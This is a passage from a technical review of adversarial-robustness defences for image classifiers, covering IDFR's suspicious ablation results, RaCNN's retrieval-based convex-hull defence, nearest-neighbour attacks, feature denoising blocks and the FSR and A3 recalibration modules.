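In the ablation, the denoiser's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM rises from 86.7% at ε = 4 to 90.5% at ε = 8 and 92.2% at ε = 16. Accuracy also rises with ε on SVHN. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage of IDFR, but an attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 16 could submit the image made for ε = 4, so true robust accuracy can't be higher at ε = 16 than at ε = 4.

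One possible cause is an effect that Kurakin and colleagues named label leaking. FGSM normally uses the gradient of the loss for the correct class, so its perturbation contains information about that class. Take a linear classifier with two classes, whose weight vectors are w₁ and w₂. FGSM changes every image of class 1 by

ε · sign(w₂ − w₁)

and every image of class 2 by exactly the opposite pattern. A denoiser trained on such images can learn to recognise the pattern and work out the class from it. A larger ε makes the pattern easier to recognise.

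Kurakin and colleagues saw this in networks they trained on FGSM images, which were much more accurate on new FGSM images than on clean ones. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) describes the effect as higher accuracy at larger perturbations than at smaller ones, which is the pattern in IDFR's ablation. The usual remedy is to compute the attack without the correct label. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which trains a similar denoising autoencoder on attacks computed in advance, uses the label of a target class instead. Li and colleagues mention no such precaution.

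Label leaking is only a possible explanation. The denoiser may instead have overfitted to the strongest attacks, even though its training data included clean images with added noise. Neither explanation fits the main results well, because in those results IDFR's accuracy under FGSM falls as the perturbation budget grows. The ablation may have used a denoiser trained on a different mixture of attacks.

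Both explanations would mean that the denoiser has learned what FGSM noise looks like, which wouldn't protect against other changes of the same size. In an extreme example from ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on a single-step attack that pushes each image towards its least likely class. The network was 73.9% accurate under that attack at ε = 16 but 1.5% accurate under an iterative version.

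#### Attacks that improve accuracy

Black-box attacks appear to raise the accuracy of Fast AT. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy is 81.5% on clean images and 91.8% on images attacked with black-box C&W at ε = 4. Accuracy is higher on attacked images in 14 of its 18 black-box tests on this dataset. An attack computed on another network may do no harm, but there is no obvious reason for it to raise accuracy by ten points. Label leaking is unlikely to be the cause, since Kurakin and colleagues found that it disappears with iterative attacks, and the gap here is widest for C&W and BIM, which are both iterative.

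Perhaps the clean and attacked accuracies come from different test images or different copies of the model. The JPEG compression results may have a similar mismatch. Compression at a fixed quality involves no training or randomness, so the same network should be equally accurate on the same compressed images. Yet at the lowest quality setting, VGG-16's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images is 71.0% in the black-box results and 67.5% in the white-box results, although the undefended network scores 92.6% in both.

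### Two versions of the results

The companion paper by Liu and colleagues, which reached its journal in June 2021, reports many of the same experiments. Both papers give the same figures for the other defences they share, apart from two small differences. IDFR's own figures under black-box BIM are mostly higher in the paper by Li and colleagues, which appeared in November 2021. The table compares IDFR's figures with those of Fast AT, the strongest competitor in these tests, at budgets of 4, 8 and 16.

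| Dataset and network | Fast AT, both papers | IDFR, Liu and colleagues | IDFR, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 90.1 / 90.8 / 87.1 | 90.4 / 88.7 / 82.6 | 90.4 / 91.7 / 88.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91.0 / 90.7 / 87.5 | 90.2 / 88.0 / 83.1 | 91.2 / 90.9 / 89.1 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 72.0 / 70.3 / 68.2 | 71.5 / 69.8 / 64.5 | 73.4 / 71.8 / 69.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.5 / 73.7 / 72.9 | 75.5 / 73.1 / 69.3 | 75.5 / 74.1 / 73.3 |

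The changes reverse the ranking. In the journal paper, Fast AT beats IDFR in ten of the twelve tests and ties in one. In the later paper, IDFR wins eleven and ties in the other.

Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. A change to the BIM attack should also have altered the other defences' figures. Better training of IDFR should have altered its accuracy under FGSM, but that accuracy is the same in both papers for all twelve combinations of dataset, network and budget. Li and colleagues may have trained a separate denoiser for each attack and later improved only the one for BIM, which would make the results even more specific to attacks known in advance.

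The restorer's gain under FGSM at ε = 16 also differs between the papers. It is 0.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on SVHN in the journal paper, but 1.2 and 1.3 in the later paper. The denoiser alone has the same accuracy in both. In the journal paper's tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the restorer added 0.2 points under FGSM and 0.7 under C&W, also at ε = 16.

An independent replication could settle which figures are right, but no replication or adaptive attack on IDFR appears to have been published. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Li and colleagues released their code, so other researchers could run PGD through all four parts of the system, with small steps, random starting points and enough iterations for the attack to stop improving. Running it with and without the restorer would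 show whether those six layers still help once the attacker can see them. HGD's accuracy fell to 0% under a similar attack, and IDFR has no obvious feature that would prevent the same result.

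## Replacing a feature with a point in the convex hull of its neighbours

IDFR mixes embeddings only during training, so its repaired features can fall outside the convex hull of real features. *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhao and Cho, 2018) keeps features inside the hull by design. Its network, RaCNN, finds the known images most similar to the input and gives the head a weighted average of those images' features instead of the input's own feature. The head therefore receives only points inside a convex hull of real features.

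Under small perturbations of CIFAR-10 images, RaCNN was far more accurate than an ordinary network. On ImageNet, the gains were less consistent, and accuracy on unperturbed images fell more. The hull helps only if enough of the known images used to form it come from the right class. Attackers of related systems have been able to change which images the search finds.

### How the network builds the hull

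Zhao and Cho picture natural images as lying on a thin surface, the data manifold, inside the much larger space of all possible images. Some adversarial examples lie off this surface, where the network had no training examples. Others lie on it, in the gaps between training examples. Zhao and Cho use the convex hull to defend against examples off the surface, and an extra training step called local mixup to defend against those on it.

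RaCNN processes an image x in four steps:

1. A pretrained encoder φ′ computes a feature for x, and a search engine finds the K images in a candidate set whose φ′ features are closest to it.
2. A second encoder φ computes the feature h of the input and the features h₁, …, h_K of the K neighbours.
3. An attention step gives each neighbour a weight and averages the neighbours' features.
4. The head g classifies the average.

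The candidate set was the training set for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a separate set of 531,000 images for SVHN. Zhao and Cho kept the encoder φ′ frozen and normally trained φ together with the attention step and the head. On ImageNet, they used a single frozen encoder as both φ and φ′ to save time.

Attention is a standard way for a network to learn how much weight to give each of several items. Here it works as follows:

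β_k = h_kᵀ U h

α_k = exp(β_k) / Σ_j exp(β_j)

P(x) = Σ_k α_k h_k

U is a matrix of learned weights, and the score β_k measures how well neighbour k matches the input. The second line turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, so P(x) lies in the convex hull of the neighbours' features.

The input's own feature h affects the result only through these weights. With ten neighbours, the head's only information about the image is which ten images the search returned and nine free weights, which determine the tenth. An attacker who can't change the neighbours can only move the point within their hull. The same restriction discards detail that could help with clean images, which probably explains part of RaCNN's loss of clean accuracy.

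### Attention in place of projection

Zhao and Cho call the attention step a "trainable projection". It differs from a geometric projection, which maps a point to the closest point in the hull.

Suppose the hull is the triangle from the first section, with neighbours at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The input feature is (3, 2), just outside the triangle, and U is the identity matrix, so each score is an inner product. The scores are 0, 12 and 8. Exponentiating them turns the difference of 4 between the second and third scores into a ratio of about 55 to 1, so the weights are roughly 0.00001, 0.982 and 0.018. Attention returns (3.93, 0.07), which is very close to the second neighbour. The point in the triangle closest to the input is (2.5, 1.5), which gives the second neighbour 62.5% of the weight and the third 37.5%.

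Attention and projection both replace the feature with a point in the convex hull of its neighbours, but they restore it differently. If the second neighbour is a cat and the third is a dog, attention gives the head a feature that is almost entirely cat, while projection gives it a mixture. The table includes two more inputs.

| Input feature | Closest point in the hull | Point chosen by attention |
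|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (2.5, 1.5) | (3.93, 0.07) |
| (2, 3) | (1.5, 2.5) | (0.07, 3.93) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.98, 1.98) |

The last row shows that attention can move a feature that was already inside the hull, which projection never does. The first two rows matter more for security because they show that attention can amplify a small change in h, as the encoder's layers can, even when the neighbours are right. The inputs (3, 2) and (2, 3) are 1.4 apart, and attention sends them to points 5.5 apart. Projection onto a fixed hull never increases the distance between two points, and the projections of these inputs are also 1.4 apart.

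How sharply it does so depends on U. If U is a tenth of the identity matrix, the input (3, 2) goes to (2.03, 1.36), which is much closer to the true projection. Training could produce a U like this, but the loss rewards correct classification and has no term for keeping the output close to the input.

Zhao and Cho rejected exact projection as computationally infeasible for features with hundreds of dimensions, which seems too pessimistic. With ten neighbours, projection requires finding only ten weights, and the dimension matters only for computing the inner products between the features. A better argument for attention is that the head may misclassify the closest point in the hull, whereas attention can learn to select a point that the head classifies correctly.

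### Local mixup

Ordinary training uses only one point per hull, the one computed by attention, and the head may perform badly elsewhere in the hull. Local mixup trains the head on random points from the whole hull. It draws a set of weights uniformly at random from all those that are non-negative and sum to one, then uses them to average both the neighbours' features and their labels. If the neighbours are two frogs and a truck, with weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the head trains on the mixed feature with the label "0.7 frog, 0.3 truck".

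Local mixup blends only images that the search returned together, rather than random pairs as in standard mixup, because the head only needs to classify points in the hulls of those images. Unlike IDFR's mixing, it can combine images from different classes, and the labels reflect this.

Uniform random weights are rarely as concentrated on one neighbour as the attention weights in the example. With ten neighbours, the largest weight averages about 29%. Local mixup therefore trains mostly on points near the middle of the hull, while the ordinary training steps cover the points that attention usually produces. Points near the middle could become important when an attack disturbs the attention weights.

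### Accuracy under attack

Zhao and Cho tested two attacks. In the direct attack, the attacker has access to everything except the search engine and its candidate set. The search supplies no gradient, so the attack can only follow gradients through the attention weights. In the retrieval attack, the attacker has φ′ and the ordinary classifier g′ that Zhao and Cho trained on top of it, and computes adversarial images against the two together, since an image that misleads g′ may also have misleading neighbours.

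The papers measure perturbations by their mean squared error, as a fraction of the squared pixel range. Multiplying its square root by 255 gives a typical change per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the retrieval attack, at the largest size listed for each method. DeepFool is an iterative attack that looks for the shortest way across a classifier's decision boundary.

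| Network | Clean | FGSM, typical change 5.1 | Iterative FGSM, 2.3 | DeepFool, 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 85.15 | 4.22 | 2.59 | 0.34 |
| RaCNN, K = 5 | 72.57 | 24.55 | 45.46 | 60.96 |
| RaCNN, K = 5, local mixup | 75.60 | 28.11 | 48.12 | 63.55 |
| RaCNN, K = 10 | 79.52 | 33.77 | 55.27 | 71.14 |
| RaCNN, K = 10, local mixup | 80.80 | 33.47 | 54.36 | 71.26 |

The best version lost a little over four points of accuracy on clean images but gained more than 50 under iterative FGSM. The attacks were mild, though. The usual limit for CIFAR-10, ε = 8, lets an attack change every pixel value by more than three times as much as the iterative attack did.

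Doubling the number of neighbours from five to ten raised accuracy by about seven points on clean CIFAR-10 images and by nine or ten under attack. One likely reason is that a larger set more often includes the right class. On SVHN, the same change added only 1.4 points on clean images and slightly lowered accuracy under the strongest FGSM attacks. Zhao and Cho suggest that photographs of house numbers vary less than photographs of general objects, so extra neighbours add less new information.

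The effect of local mixup is less consistent. On CIFAR-10, it added around three points in every column with five neighbours and almost nothing with ten. Zhao and Cho attribute this to the number of pairs of neighbours, which rises from 10 to 45, so each pair gets a smaller share of the same amount of mixing. The SVHN results don't fit that explanation, because mixup added 4.3 points with five neighbours and 5.8 with ten under the strongest FGSM attack.

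#### ImageNet

The ImageNet figures count a prediction as correct if the right class is among the network's top five. RaCNN's clean accuracy was 77.7%, against 89.0% for the ordinary network. FGSM at the smallest listed size, a typical change of 2.6, left RaCNN with 20.17% and the ordinary network with 15%. (The text of the paper gives RaCNN's figure as 0.20, evidently as a fraction instead of a percentage.)

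Iterative FGSM shows how suddenly the protection gives out:

| Typical change per pixel value | Ordinary network | RaCNN, K = 10, local mixup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9.6 | 77.3 |
| 1.1 | 3.6 | 65.0 |
| 1.6 | 1.8 | 17.7 |

At the first size, the attack has almost no effect on RaCNN. At twice that size, which is still invisible to a person, RaCNN loses most of its accuracy. Zhao and Cho also found that on ImageNet, unlike on the smaller datasets, the retrieval attack sometimes did more harm than the direct attack. This may be because the shared encoder allows one perturbation to corrupt both the choice of neighbours and the attention weights.

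The published version, *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks against Adversarial Examples* (Zhao and Cho, 2019), compared RaCNN with other defences under a direct PGD attack on ImageNet. The perturbation vector could be up to 6% of the length of the image vector. For an image of medium brightness, that is a typical change of about 8 in each pixel value on the 0–255 scale. Under this attack, the ordinary network had 3.1% accuracy and RaCNN had 25.9%. Retrieving a larger pool and choosing the neighbours from it at random raised RaCNN's accuracy to 28.4%. A much simpler defence, which averages an ordinary network's predictions over random crops of the image, reached 41.5%.

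The paper nevertheless claims by far the best results among "proactive" defences, which change the network or its training. The only other defence of that type in the comparison is adversarial logit pairing (a variant of adversarial training), which scored 24.5%.

### When the neighbours come from the wrong class

Suppose the search returns ten pictures of dogs for an attacked picture of a cat. Every point in the hull is then a weighted average of dog features, and a head trained to recognise dogs will classify it as a dog whatever the weights. If four of the ten pictures are of cats, attention can still correct the prediction by giving them most of the weight. The hull keeps unfamiliar features from reaching the head, but it can't recover a class that the search has missed. The choice of neighbours depends on φ′, an ordinary encoder with no protection of its own.

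Zhao and Cho attribute RaCNN's robustness largely to the stability of the search. They give the example of a picture of a fish. After an attack strong enough to fool an ordinary network, most of the retrieved images still showed fish, though sometimes of a different species.

They also give a less reassuring reason in a footnote to the 2018 paper, where they say they believe that the search, which has no gradient, adds to the robustness against white-box attacks. In the 2019 version they state this as a fact, but they don't measure how much it contributes in either version. Gradients are also a concern in a companion paper by Zhao, Li and Cho, *Retrieval as a defense mechanism against adversarial examples in convolutional neural networks*, which begins from the fact that end-to-end differentiable networks make their gradients available.

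A missing gradient makes an attack harder to compute, but it doesn't remove the adversarial examples. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) recounts how adaptive attacks soon broke many defences that relied on obfuscated (hidden or useless) gradients. *ATAC* (2025), which describes a test-time defence for an image-and-text model, treats testing against adaptive attacks as a requirement for any test-time defence, especially one with non-differentiable parts. In its own tests, the attacker has access to every component and setting.

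RaCNN was not tested against an attack of that kind. The direct attack leaves out the search, and the retrieval attack leaves out the attention step and the head. These omissions can affect the measured accuracy. On ImageNet, RaCNN's accuracy under DeepFool was 35.74%, 35.72% and 35.71% at the three perturbation sizes, so allowing larger perturbations made almost no difference. DeepFool stops once it has fooled its target, which in the retrieval attack is g′, and does not try to change the neighbours any further. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how RaCNN would perform against an attacker who kept trying to change the neighbours.

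Some evidence suggests that missing gradients don't fully explain RaCNN's robustness. If they did, the Boundary attack should have done better than the others, because it uses no gradients, only the network's final decisions. Instead, it was the attack RaCNN resisted best. On ImageNet, however, Zhao and Cho could run it on only 200 images.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the hidden candidate set was the public training set, so an attacker could rebuild it. An adaptive attacker could then push φ′(x) towards images of a chosen wrong class, rerun the search, adjust the image to shift the attention weights, and repeat.

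### Gradients through a nearest-neighbour search

Such an attack needs a usable gradient for the search, and Sitawarin and Wagner showed how to get one in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019). They attacked deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN), which Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel proposed in 2018. DkNN finds the 75 training images nearest to an input at each layer of a network and predicts a class from their labels. It depends on the same kind of search as RaCNN, though it doesn't average features.

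A training image either counts as a neighbour or doesn't, and this on-off rule has no useful gradient. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced it with a smooth one. An image x_i counts if its distance from the input is below a threshold η, so they pass the distance through a sigmoid, a function that rises gradually from 0 to 1 around that threshold. The attack looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

Σ_i Σ_l w_i · σ(‖f_l(x_i) − f_l(x + δ)‖ − η_l)

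over a chosen set of training images i and all layers l. The weight w_i is +1 for images of the wrong class that the attacker wants and −1 for images of the original class. Minimising the sum therefore pulls the input close to the former and away from the latter. The attack doesn't even have to repeat the search, because Sitawarin and Wagner fix the thresholds and choose the training images once at the start.

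On MNIST, DkNN was 98.8% accurate on clean images. Papernot and McDaniel's adaptive attack, which imitates the first-layer features of a single image from another class, reduced accuracy to 88.9% at a budget of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new attack reduced it to 17.4% at the same budget and to zero at 0.3. A version that limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation also reduced accuracy to zero. These budgets are large, since 0.2 corresponds to 51 on the 0–255 scale, and a few of the altered digits might mislead a person too. MNIST is also one of the easiest datasets to defend.

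DkNN also reports a credibility score, which is low when the neighbours disagree more than usual. Rejecting every image with a score below 0.1 would lower clean accuracy to 91.2% and still accept 28% of the adversarial images made at 0.2. *AdvKnn* (2019) describes another way to deal with the missing gradient, using a differentiable block that approximates the distribution of the nearest neighbours.

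Among the neighbours that Sitawarin and Wagner display for an attacked digit, most of those in the first layer still belonged to the correct class, but nearly all of those in the last layer belonged to the wrong one. RaCNN searches for neighbours using features from the end of its convolutional layers, where the damage has had the most layers to grow through.

Zhao and Cho point out that a search on raw pixels would be extremely hard to fool with an invisible change. Consistent with this, Sitawarin and Wagner's gradient attack on MNIST needed perturbations about three times as long to fool a nearest-neighbour classifier on pixels as to fool DkNN (6.6 against 2.2 on average). But pixel distance is a poor guide to what a photograph shows. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) names low accuracy on most real-world datasets as a main drawback of plain nearest-neighbour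 classifiers, and proposes searching on a network's representations as a compromise.

### Neighbours for each part of an image

*PeerNets* (Svoboda, Masci and colleagues, 2018) applies the averaging at a finer scale. A convolutional feature map has a vector of channel values at each position. For each vector in the input's map, a PeerNet finds the ten most similar vectors in the maps of a set of other images, called peers, and replaces the original with an attention-weighted average of those ten. The weights are positive and sum to one, so each new vector lies in the convex hull of its ten neighbours.

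The ten vectors can come from different places in different images, so the layer might replace the vector for a patch of a car with a combination of vectors from a truck and a ship. The peers therefore don't have to belong to the input's class, as long as they contain similar parts. For CIFAR-10, 50 randomly chosen peers were enough. Svoboda and colleagues placed two of these layers in a ResNet-32 and trained them with the rest of the network.

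Svoboda and colleagues' strongest results are against universal perturbations. When the perturbation's norm was up to 10% of an average image's, the ordinary ResNet-32 kept 22.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the PeerNet kept 70.0%. On clean images, the PeerNet was less accurate than the ResNet (89.3% against 92.7%). The researchers computed a new perturbation for each network rather than reusing the ResNet's on the PeerNet. A PeerNet with twice as many channels in its later layers reached 90.7% on clean images but only 60.8% on perturbed ones.

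The tests with image-specific attacks are less convincing. At a budget of 0.1 on the 0–1 scale, iterative gradient descent fooled the PeerNet on 22% of images and the ordinary network on 59%. Single-step FGSM fooled them on 61.6% and 89.7% at the same budget. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that iterative attacks do better than single-step ones, and here they did much worse, even on the undefended network. None of the attacks used a smooth substitute for the neighbour search, as Sitawarin and Wagner's did. Nobody appears to have since run that kind of adaptive test on either PeerNets or RaCNN.

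### Billions of neighbours

If the right class is missing from the neighbours, a larger candidate set might supply it. Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, tried databases of up to 50 billion images from the web. They found the 50 images nearest to the input, classified each one with an ordinary ResNet-50 and averaged the predicted probabilities, giving more weight to confident predictions. The average lies in the convex hull of the neighbours' predictions rather than their features, and the input affects it only through the choice of neighbours.

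The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent under an oblivious PGD attack on the ResNet-50, with the same 6% limit as in RaCNN's comparison.

| Image database | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.1 | 3.8 |
| ImageNet training set, 1.3 million | 47.1 | 28.6 |
| Flickr photographs, 100 million | 61.3 | 30.9 |
| Images with hashtags matching ImageNet classes, 1 billion | 68.1 | 46.2 |
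| Unselected images, 50 billion | 67.6 | 42.7 |

Accuracy rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the database. Selection helped too. A billion images with relevant hashtags gave better results than 50 billion unselected images, although the larger database also used more heavily compressed features. With the ImageNet training set alone, clean accuracy was 47.1%, compared with 60.2% for RaCNN, which used the same images and a smaller network. Training the attention step and the head to work with neighbours seems to recover much of the accuracy that a plain average loses.

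Dubey and colleagues also varied which layer supplied the features for the search. Later layers gave higher accuracy overall, but accuracy with earlier layers fell less as the attack grew stronger. This matches the order in which DkNN's neighbours went wrong.

Zhao and Cho had tried to fool a classifier built on the search encoder, hoping that the neighbours would change too. Dubey and colleagues attacked the search more directly, in one case by driving the input's feature away from the features of its original neighbours. When the attacker had the defender's database, the defence gave only "limited robustness" against an attack of just ten steps. It did better when the attacker's database shared few images with the defender's. Dubey and colleagues call this security by obfuscation, and argue that it may still be practical because an outsider would struggle to collect the same hundreds of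 millions of images. A database is also easier to replace than a trained network's weights.

But an attacker may not need the database. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tests image search with an attack that moves the query's embedding as far as possible from its clean position, which requires only the encoder. If the embedding moves far enough, its neighbours will change regardless of what the database contains. Dubey and colleagues didn't try this attack, and it would apply equally to RaCNN's hidden candidate set.

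The 2025 paper also suggests a remedy. In a comparison by eye on photographs of everyday scenes, a search that used an adversarially robust version of CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in a shared space, still returned images with the right content after the attack, while searches that used two other measures of image similarity, DreamSim and LipSim, did not. On clean queries, the robust encoder's results were about as good as DreamSim's. Finding the right neighbours under attack therefore probably requires making the encoder robust first, and RaCNN's φ′ was not trained to be robust.

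## Restoration modules trained together with the network

Adversarial training is the usual way to make an encoder robust, and a designer can add a restoration module before that training starts. The training attacks then pass through the module, so the module and the rest of the network learn to resist perturbations aimed at both. HGD and the regeneration units, by contrast, protected networks with frozen weights.

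Restoration modules trained together with the network still help slightly when the attacker has their gradients. On CIFAR-10, the best of them adds about three percentage points of accuracy under AutoAttack, and most of that gain remains when researchers switch the module off after training.

### Averaging within the feature map

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues added four denoising blocks to a ResNet-152 for ImageNet. The main operation in the block, called non-local means, replaces the vector x_i at position i of a feature map with a weighted average of the vectors at every position in the same map:

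y_i = (1/C(x)) · Σ_j f(x_i, x_j) · x_j

The weight f(x_i, x_j) measures how well positions i and j match, and C(x) is a normalising factor. Images tend to repeat themselves, so a patch of sky can be averaged with many similar patches. If the noise differs from patch to patch, averaging cancels much of it.

In the most accurate version, the weights come from the same exponential formula as RaCNN's attention, so each y_i lies in the convex hull of the map's own vectors. These vectors all come from the attacked image, so the attack has distorted the hull too, whereas PeerNets average vectors from other images.

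The block's output doesn't stay in this hull, because a 1×1 convolution mixes the channels of the average and a residual connection adds the result to the original x_i. Another version uses plain inner products as weights, which don't sum to one, and it was almost as accurate, so the hull seems to contribute little.

Both extra steps matter. Removing the 1×1 convolution lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 55.7% to 52.1%, slightly below the 52.5% of a network with no blocks. Training failed without the residual connection. Xie and colleagues conclude that averaging removes useful signal along with the noise, so the network has to be able to combine the averaged features with the original ones.

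They trained the whole network only on attacked images, generated with 30 steps of PGD at ε = 16. Training took 52 hours on 128 GPUs even for the version without blocks. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Adversarial training alone | With four denoising blocks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 62.3 | 65.3 | 3.0 |
| PGD, 10 steps, ε = 16 | 52.5 | 55.7 | 3.2 |
| PGD, 2,000 steps, ε = 16 | 39.2 | 42.6 | 3.4 |
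| Five black-box attacks, ε = 32 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 3.3 |

The PGD attacker's gradients passed through the blocks, so the gain doesn't depend on the attacker ignoring them. But each attack targeted a random wrong class, and an attacker who chose the easiest class could do more damage.

Most of the robustness came from the training. The previous best result under ten-step PGD was 27.9%, for an Inception v3 trained with adversarial logit pairing. The ResNet-152 without blocks beat this by 24.6 points, and adding the blocks increased the margin to 27.8 points.

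The black-box test shows the same thing. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies all five attacked versions correctly. HGD, which won the 2017 competition, scored 0.04%, while the adversarially trained network with no denoising scored 43.1%. In the 2018 competition, which used the same rule with 48 unknown attacks, an entry with denoising blocks throughout the network won with 50.6%, ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up.

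It's less clear that the blocks work by removing adversarial noise. Clean images contain none, yet accuracy on them also rose by three points. When Xie and colleagues trained the networks on clean images only, the blocks made no significant difference. Perhaps the blocks help a network fit adversarial training examples, which would improve accuracy on all images.

Extra capacity doesn't fully explain the improvement. Under PGD, "null" blocks, which keep the 1×1 convolution but do no averaging, helped less than every type of denoising. Under the black-box attacks, filters that averaged only neighbouring positions were not convincingly better than null blocks.

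Borkar and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that denoising every channel can over-correct those that contain little noise.

### Repairing activations instead of suppressing them

Two modules from 2021, CAS and CIFS, go further than denoising and suppress whole channels that seem irrelevant to the correct class. Kim, Cho and colleagues argue in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) that this discards information. Their module, FSR, tries to repair the misleading activations instead.

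*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) defines a feature as useful if it correlates with the correct label on ordinary data, and as non-robust if a permitted perturbation can destroy that correlation. Many features may be both. From this, Kim and colleagues infer that non-robust activations still hold clues to the correct class during an attack.

That doesn't follow directly, because the 2019 paper also points out that an attacker can make such features correlate negatively with the correct label. A feature that helps classify a clean image may therefore be misleading on an attacked one. Kim and colleagues tested whether a module can still extract anything useful from such features.

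#### How the module works

FSR takes in a feature map f and processes it in five steps:

1. A small convolutional network, the Separation Net, gives every activation a robustness score r.
2. A smooth function turns each score into a mask value m between 0 and 1.
3. The mask splits the map into a robust part, f⁺ = m · f, and a non-robust part, f⁻ = (1 − m) · f.
4. A second small network, the Recalibration Net R, computes a correction for the non-robust part: f̃⁻ = f⁻ + (1 − m) · R(f⁻).
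5. The module adds the two parts, and f̃ = f⁺ + f̃⁻ goes on to the next layer.

The products here are taken activation by activation. The smooth function in step 2 is a Gumbel softmax, which adds random noise to the scores during training. At test time the noise terms are equal and cancel, which leaves m = σ(r/0.1), where σ is the sigmoid. A score of 0.3 then gives a mask value of 0.95, and a score of −0.3 gives 0.05, so the mask is nearly binary but still has a gradient. The gradient was important, since accuracy under AutoAttack with a hard mask of zeros and ones was 44.26%, hardly better than the 44.11% without the module.

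The two masks add up to one, so f⁺ + f⁻ is just f. Substituting this into step 5 gives

f̃ = f + (1 − m) · R(f⁻)

FSR keeps the whole original feature and adds a correction, much like a denoising block or a regeneration unit. The mask limits the correction mainly to activations with low scores.

#### The losses

To teach the mask what "robust" means, Kim and colleagues attach a small auxiliary classifier that predicts a class from each part separately. Let y be the correct class and y′ the wrong class that the full network rates highest. The two extra losses are

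L_sep = −log p⁺(y) − log p⁻(y′)

L_rec = −log p̃⁻(y)

where p⁺, p⁻ and p̃⁻ are the auxiliary classifier's probabilities for the robust, non-robust and recalibrated parts. L_sep is low when the robust part indicates the correct class and the non-robust part indicates the most tempting wrong one. L_rec is low when the recalibrated part indicates the correct class. Training adds both to the usual adversarial training loss.

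As in IDFR, no loss compares a repaired feature with the clean one, so "restored" means only that a classifier predicts the right label. *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a similar label-based recalibration layer for objects seen in several views, but the layer is meant to recover only features that an attack has changed slightly.

#### Is there anything left to recover?

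Kim and colleagues placed FSR after the last block of a ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD at ε = 8. To see what each part contributed, they sent different parts to the head and measured accuracy under AutoAttack. They also found the five nearest clean-image features and checked how often a weighted vote among them gave the correct class.

| Feature sent on | AutoAttack | Five nearest neighbours |
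|---|---|---|
| Non-robust part, f⁻ | 28.39 | 54.69 |
| Recalibrated part, f̃⁻ | 44.52 | 66.34 |
| Robust part, f⁺ | 45.82 | 66.21 |
| Full output, f̃ | 46.41 | 70.91 |

The discarded activations carry information, since the non-robust part alone gives 28% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. After recalibration, it is nearly as accurate as the robust part. But combining the two adds only 0.59 points to the robust part under AutoAttack, so most of the recovered information seems to duplicate what the robust part already contains. The neighbour test supports the argument more strongly, with a gain of 4.7 points.

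Retraining with half of the module missing gives similar results. Under AutoAttack, the whole module added 2.30 points to adversarial training, separation without recalibration added 0.85, and recalibration of the whole map without separation added 1.36. The network trained without recalibration scored 44.96%, while the network trained with the whole module scored 45.82% when the recalibrated part was left out at test time. Recalibration therefore appears to improve the other layers during training, even if its output is discarded at test time. Kim and colleagues report no equivalent of the null block, such as a few extra layers trained without the special losses.

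FSR's other results are mixed. Kim and colleagues report gains of "up to 8.57%", the largest of which was measured with 20-step PGD on SVHN. The same network's gain falls to 4.8 points when an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four of their white-box attacks. Placing the module after the first block instead of the last made the ResNet-18 slightly less robust than it was with no module.

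Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 81.5%, a loss larger than the gain under AutoAttack. Kim and colleagues explain that clean images contain no malicious activations, so the module sometimes alters useful ones. Their supplement suggests that the design of L_sep also contributes to the drop. When they trained the non-robust part to predict all classes equally instead of the likeliest wrong one, clean accuracy was 85.2%. Accuracy against the worst of the four attacks was 47.9%, compared with 48.3% for the standard design. Most people would probably accept losing 0.4 points under attack to gain 3.7 points on clean images.

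*Harmonizing Feature Maps* (2024), which proposes a competing module, argues against any reuse of non-robust activations. In its attention maps, FSR's activations spread into parts of the image unrelated to the object. The paper shows only a few example images, which don't establish how often this happens.

### Turning channels down, and learning from turning them up

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, agree that deleting non-robust features is wasteful, but they see FSR's Recalibration Net as ordinary extra layers whose contribution is hard to interpret. Their module, A3, only rescales channels. It adds 0.27 million parameters to a ResNet-18 that has 11.17 million, while FSR adds 1.26 million.

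A3 first averages each channel over all positions, multiplies the resulting vector by a learned matrix, and uses a Gumbel softmax to give each channel a mask value m close to 0 or 1. It then adds up the absolute activations, over all channels to get s₁ and over the masked channels to get s₂. The scaling factor is

f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

For a channel with m = 1, the scale S is f, and for a channel with m = 0 it is 1 − f. The module can then do one of two things to the features z:

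- Attenuation: z_att = z · (1 − S)
- Amplification: z_amp = z · (1 + S)

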